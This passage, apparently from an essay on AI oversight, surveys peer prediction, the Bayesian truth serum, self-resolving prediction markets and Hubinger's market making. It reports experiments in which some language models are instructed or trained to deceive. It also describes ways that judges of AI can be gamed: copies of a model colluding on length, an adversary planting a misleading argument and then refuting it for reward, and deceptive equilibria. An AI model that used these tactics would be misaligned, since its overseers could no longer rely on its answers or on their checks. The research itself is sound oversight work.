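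The loss may be small when competitors know much the same things. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other forecasters' predictions. Those assigned to do this were as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. But forecasters who read the same news have little private information to withhold. A model that knows more than everyone who might judge it is like the team that overheard Putin, and it needs a reward that makes its extra knowledge worth reporting.

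### Answers that are more popular than people predicted

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people for their answer and also for a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted. A related payment scheme that Prelec published in 2004, the *Bayesian truth serum*, gives each answer a score of

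ln(actual share of votes / predicted share of votes)

and also pays people for accurate predictions.

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is. Suppose 65% say yes, and people predicted on average that 75% would. A yes answer scores ln(0.65/0.75) = −0.14, and a no answer scores ln(0.35/0.25) = +0.34. The minority earns more, even though the scoring doesn't use the correct answer.

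This works because people who know the truth often also know about the common mistake. In Prelec and colleagues' data, people who answered yes thought almost everyone would agree with them, while the informed minority who answered no expected to be outnumbered. The minority predicted other people's answers more accurately, and their predictions lowered the predicted yes vote less than their own answers lowered the actual yes vote.

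The formal argument compares two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't. People know these figures but aren't sure which world they live in, so their predictions of the yes vote lie between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, which is lower than the average prediction and so indicates that Philadelphia isn't the capital. A majority vote can't show this, because most people say yes in both worlds.

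Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem either. Prelec and colleagues construct two cases in which ideal reasoners cast the same votes with the same confidence, but the right answers differ. The averages in the fourth row follow from their figures.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes | 67% | 67% |
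| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two cases. In the Philadelphia case, two thirds of people would say yes even if the answer were no, so a large yes vote is weak evidence. In the Columbia case, only a sixth would, so a large yes vote is stronger evidence.

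Prelec and colleagues tried the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split in the answers, which gave the method little information.

Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they tend to guess low when they don't recognise a work. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of guessing above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. A majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter, much as the average in Morris and Shin's game keeps the public error. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about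 25%.

None of this helps when there is no informed minority. If every judge makes the same mistake, the wrong answer gets 100% of the votes. No prediction can be higher than that, so the method selects the wrong answer or declares a tie. This would have happened on the 51 sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's AI models got wrong.

The payments can also change what people say. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people reported whether they recognised brand names, scientific terms and similar items, a third of which didn't exist. The scores heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and people paid according to their scores made fewer such claims.

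### Earning money with empty answers

Economists use the term *peer prediction* for methods that pay for reports by comparing them with other participants' reports. In many versions, a report earns more the better it helps to predict the others. If a method simply pays people for matching each other, they can all give the same answer to every question without reading any of them. Game theorists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*, because no one gains by being the only person to answer properly.

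Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) review the usual remedies in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. When participants answer many similar questions, the payment can use statistical patterns across them. For instance, it could be based on how often two raters match on the same question, minus how often they match on different ones. Suppose two raters judge 100 solutions, half of them correct, and each rater is independently right 90% of the time. They agree 82% of the time on the same solution and about 50% of the time on two different solutions, so they score 32 points. Raters who approve everything agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and score zero. Prelec's score also gives zero, ln(1/1), to an answer that everybody gives and everybody predicted.

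Collusion is harder to prevent. If both raters approve the longer half of the solutions, they agree 100% of the time on the same solution and 50% on different ones. They score 50 points, more than the honest pair. This can happen without any arrangement, because two copies of a model may both favour long answers. The raters could also both swap the meanings of "correct" and "incorrect", and their answers would predict each other as well as before. Peer prediction measures whether reports carry shared information, but concluding that the information concerns the truth requires further assumptions.

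### A small expert that compares larger models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Their conference slides explain the idea with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but the correct one is 4, because going round the larger circle adds a rotation. Someone who knows this can guess that other people will say 3, but someone who says 3 has little reason to expect others to say 4. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance test, and the person who set it got the answer wrong.

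The scoring uses three roles. Each *participant* answers the question. A separate model, the *expert*, then estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant who supplied the help earns

ln(probability with help) − ln(probability without help).

Suppose the expert gives Bob's actual answer a probability of 10% without seeing Alice's answer and 25% after reading it. Alice earns ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.92. If she had written something misleading that lowered the probability to 5%, she would have earned −0.69. The expert only estimates how likely Bob was to give his answer, so it never has to decide whether anyone is right. It also sees both participants' answers to three earlier questions, so it can learn how Alice's answers usually relate to Bob's. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and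 adds up the results.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the participants and the expert start from the same beliefs about how answers relate, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. If their starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, provided there are enough participants and experts with varied views. The proof treats a lie as a change to the participant's own honest answer, so it doesn't cover participants who ignore their beliefs and coordinate on something else, such as the length of the question. The expert could spot such a rule and pay nothing for it, but a weak expert might not.

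In the training experiment, four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM, which has 0.135 billion parameters. The researchers first made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than the same training with pairs chosen by an AI judge that rated answers from 1 to 10, whether the judge had 0.135 billion or 7 billion parameters.

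The result is a limited test of judge hacking. Existing models had written all the answers before training began, so the trained model couldn't try new tricks on the expert and repeat the ones that worked. The lone solver at Google DeepMind could do that over many steps. Three of the four participants were also honest, so deceptive answers differed from most of the others.

### Why the expert should be weak

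A larger gap in ability between participants and expert made deception easier to detect in most of Qiu and colleagues' tests. AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with participants more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers compare the expert to a juror. A witness has little effect on a juror who can work out most of the case alone, but a less capable juror has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more damage.

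The trend also appeared with participants from different model families, and when the deceptive participant was the question-answering policy that Wen and colleagues had trained on human-style verdicts. It wasn't perfectly regular. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5 7B answered the same questions, the honest copy got the higher score 77% of the time from an expert with 1.5 billion parameters, 44% from one with 3 billion, and 74% from one with 7 billion.

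Another test measured the correlation between the scores and correct answers for participants with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 0 means the scores are unrelated to correctness.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
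| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The figures are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong, while the scores vary continuously. Still, the 7-billion-parameter judge did better than any of the peer prediction experts, so a developer who has a judge about as capable as the participants should probably use that judge. Peer prediction is meant for cases where no such judge exists. The juror comparison explains why a stronger expert might be less useful, but not why it would favour wrong answers.

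The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied widely by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. That is sensible, but it again requires a small answer key, and an expert chosen on mathematics might do badly on history.

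The researchers also varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive participants earned more than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest participants earned more until three of the four were deceptive, when the results became mixed. Even then, a single participant would generally have earned more by being honest if the others didn't change. This gives some protection against one dishonest model, but training usually changes every copy of a model together.

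Peer prediction also has trouble rewarding exclusive information, as with the team that overheard Putin. If only Alice knows something, reporting it doesn't help anyone predict the other participants' answers, so she earns nothing for it. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group to address both this problem and collusion, since Alice can then never be sure she is the only one who knows. The slides describe these remedies as more like heuristics than robust solutions.

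### A later forecaster in place of the answer key

Srinivasan and colleagues' *self-resolving prediction market* deals with private knowledge differently. Forecasters arrive one at a time, read all the earlier forecasts and give a probability of their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the truth. If the previous forecast was p, a new forecast q earns

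f ln(q/p) + (1 − f) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

where f is the last forecast. Ann raises the forecast from 50% to 70%. If the market ends at 80%, she earns 0.17, and if it ends at 40%, she loses 0.17. The forecasters nearest the end receive a flat fee instead, and because nobody knows when the market will close, everyone has some reason to forecast carefully.

Ann does best by reporting the value she expects the last forecast to have. In Allen, Morris and Shin's share market, a similar incentive pulled prices towards public information, because the next buyers hadn't seen a trader's private signal. But here the last forecaster has read Ann's forecast and can work out what she knew. If she is honest and the last forecaster believes her, her own belief is her best prediction of their forecast. Likewise, in the one-judge version of the finance model, the policy did best by being accurate once the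 judge had the policy's private signal.

But the last forecaster learns Ann's signal only from Ann, so she might exaggerate it. The formula pays more for agreement on a confident forecast. If the last forecaster copied her, a forecast of 70% would earn 0.08 and one of 95% would earn 0.49. The flat fees prevent this by paying Ann a fixed amount unless at least k other forecasters come between her and the forecast that determines her pay. Each of them adds evidence she can't control. The upper limit on how far she can expect to shift the last forecast shrinks in proportion to (1 − δ)ᵏ, where δ measures the minimum informativeness of each forecaster's evidence. With δ = 0.1, the limit falls to 12% of its starting value after 20 forecasters and to 0.5% after 50.

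If everyone repeats the previous forecast, no one improves on it or earns more than the flat fee. The forecasters could also reach an equilibrium in which they all swap yes and no, though Srinivasan and colleagues consider this implausible.

The guarantee requires forecasters who reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs and have independent evidence once the true answer is fixed. The last condition would be the hardest for AI models to meet, because they share so many errors. Even 20 of them might do little to correct a common mistake, and the last one would repeat it with more confidence. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments but don't report any.

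### Predicting what the judge will finally believe

A judge can also serve as the later, better-informed opinion. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes training one model to predict what a person will think after hearing the relevant arguments, and a second model to supply those arguments. For a yes-or-no question, the training works as follows:

1. The *predictor* estimates the probability that the judge will finally answer yes.
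2. The *adversary* writes an argument meant to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate, and the two models repeat these steps until the estimate settles or they reach a limit.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final opinion. Training rewards the predictor for having been close to that opinion at every step, and the adversary for how far each argument moved the prediction.

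Suppose the question is whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the judge is initially sure that it is. The predictor starts at 90%. The adversary points out that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra, and the prediction drops to 20%. A reminder that Sydney is the largest city raises the prediction only to 25%. The judge's final answer is 10%, so the first prediction receives the largest penalty. After enough training, the predictor should start near 10%, leaving the adversary almost nothing to gain. Developers then discard the adversary and ask the predictor questions.

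Hubinger compares the prediction to a market price. If traders could profit from any argument that moved the price, a stable price would mean that no such argument remained. In the finance model's terms, the predictor has an agreement weight of 1, because it gains only by matching the judge. The proposal keeps that incentive and is meant to improve the judge's opinion, which the predictor has to match.

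The adversary has to be *myopic*, which means it optimizes only for the effect of its current argument. Suppose a prediction stands at 50% and an honest argument would lower it to 10%, a shift of 40 points. An adversary that planned ahead could first raise the prediction to 90% with a misleading argument, then refute that argument and bring the prediction down to 10%, for a total shift of 120 points. It could also release its information in small pieces. Hubinger would use the predictor to help check that neither model is planning ahead, and thinks this is easier to verify for a single step than for a whole debate.

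### A settled opinion can still be wrong

A stable prediction shows only that the judge has stopped changing their mind. If the judge stays sure of Sydney whatever anyone says, training rewards the predictor for forecasting Sydney. Hubinger acknowledges this possibility of a "deceptive equilibrium", where false arguments persuade the judge more than true ones. Debate has the same weakness, but its judge hears from only two sides, while the adversary in market making can raise anything that would change the judge's mind.

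His proposed safeguard is cross-examination. Each argument comes with a copy of the adversary saved when it wrote the argument, and the adversary can question or inspect that copy at the next step. If the earlier argument was a lie, exposing it would move the prediction back and earn a reward, so an adversary that expects exposure has less reason to lie. This assumes the lie can be found and the judge will accept the correction, but Carro and colleagues' judges often kept a false belief after hearing the case against it.

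A commenter on the proposal argues that market making also demands more of the judge than debate does. Suppose the judge has to learn the sum of 1,000 numbers but can check only one addition at a time. In a debate, repeatedly halving the list, as in the prime-number example, takes about 10 steps to reach a single addition the judge can check. In market making, the judge has to arrive at the sum and has no reason to trust the adversary's total for half the list, so the arguments need about 1,000 steps.

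One way round this is to let arguments cite the predictor's own answers to smaller sums. This works if the predictor learns the small sums first and builds up from there. But outside arithmetic it is often unclear which question is simpler, and wrong answers can then support each other. If the predictor answers that 2 + 5 = 8, an argument can cite this to support 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa.

### Market making with prompted models

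In November 2025, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues tested a simplified version, without any training, in *From Competition to Coordination*. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, another copy argued for whatever would shift that probability most, and the first copy answered again. The researchers stopped the exchange after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first answer to the last for each family of models.

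| Test | GPT models | Qwen3 models | Llama 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7% | +6.1% | +5.0% |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2% | +6.1% | +1.1% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0% | +6.7% | +0.9% |
| Moral intuitions (ETHICS) | +1.8% | +6.1% | +0.7% |
| Justice (ETHICS) | −1.0% | +10.0% | −0.9% |

Medium-sized models tended to gain the most. Qwen3 8B improved by 11% to 18% on every test, while gpt-oss-120b got slightly worse on four of the five. Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models can't make good use of the arguments, and that the largest have less room to improve or are overconfident in their first answer. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes raised accuracy more from its own starting point.

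Some of the gain may come simply from answering again after more thought, because the baseline is the model's first attempt rather than a second attempt made without an adversary. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies took part in good faith, and they did not test deceptive arguments. The experiment differs most from Hubinger's proposal in having no judge. The first copy states its own belief, which the researchers check against an answer key. Hubinger's predictor would learn from a person's final opinion, and the experiment gives no evidence about how often that opinion would be true.
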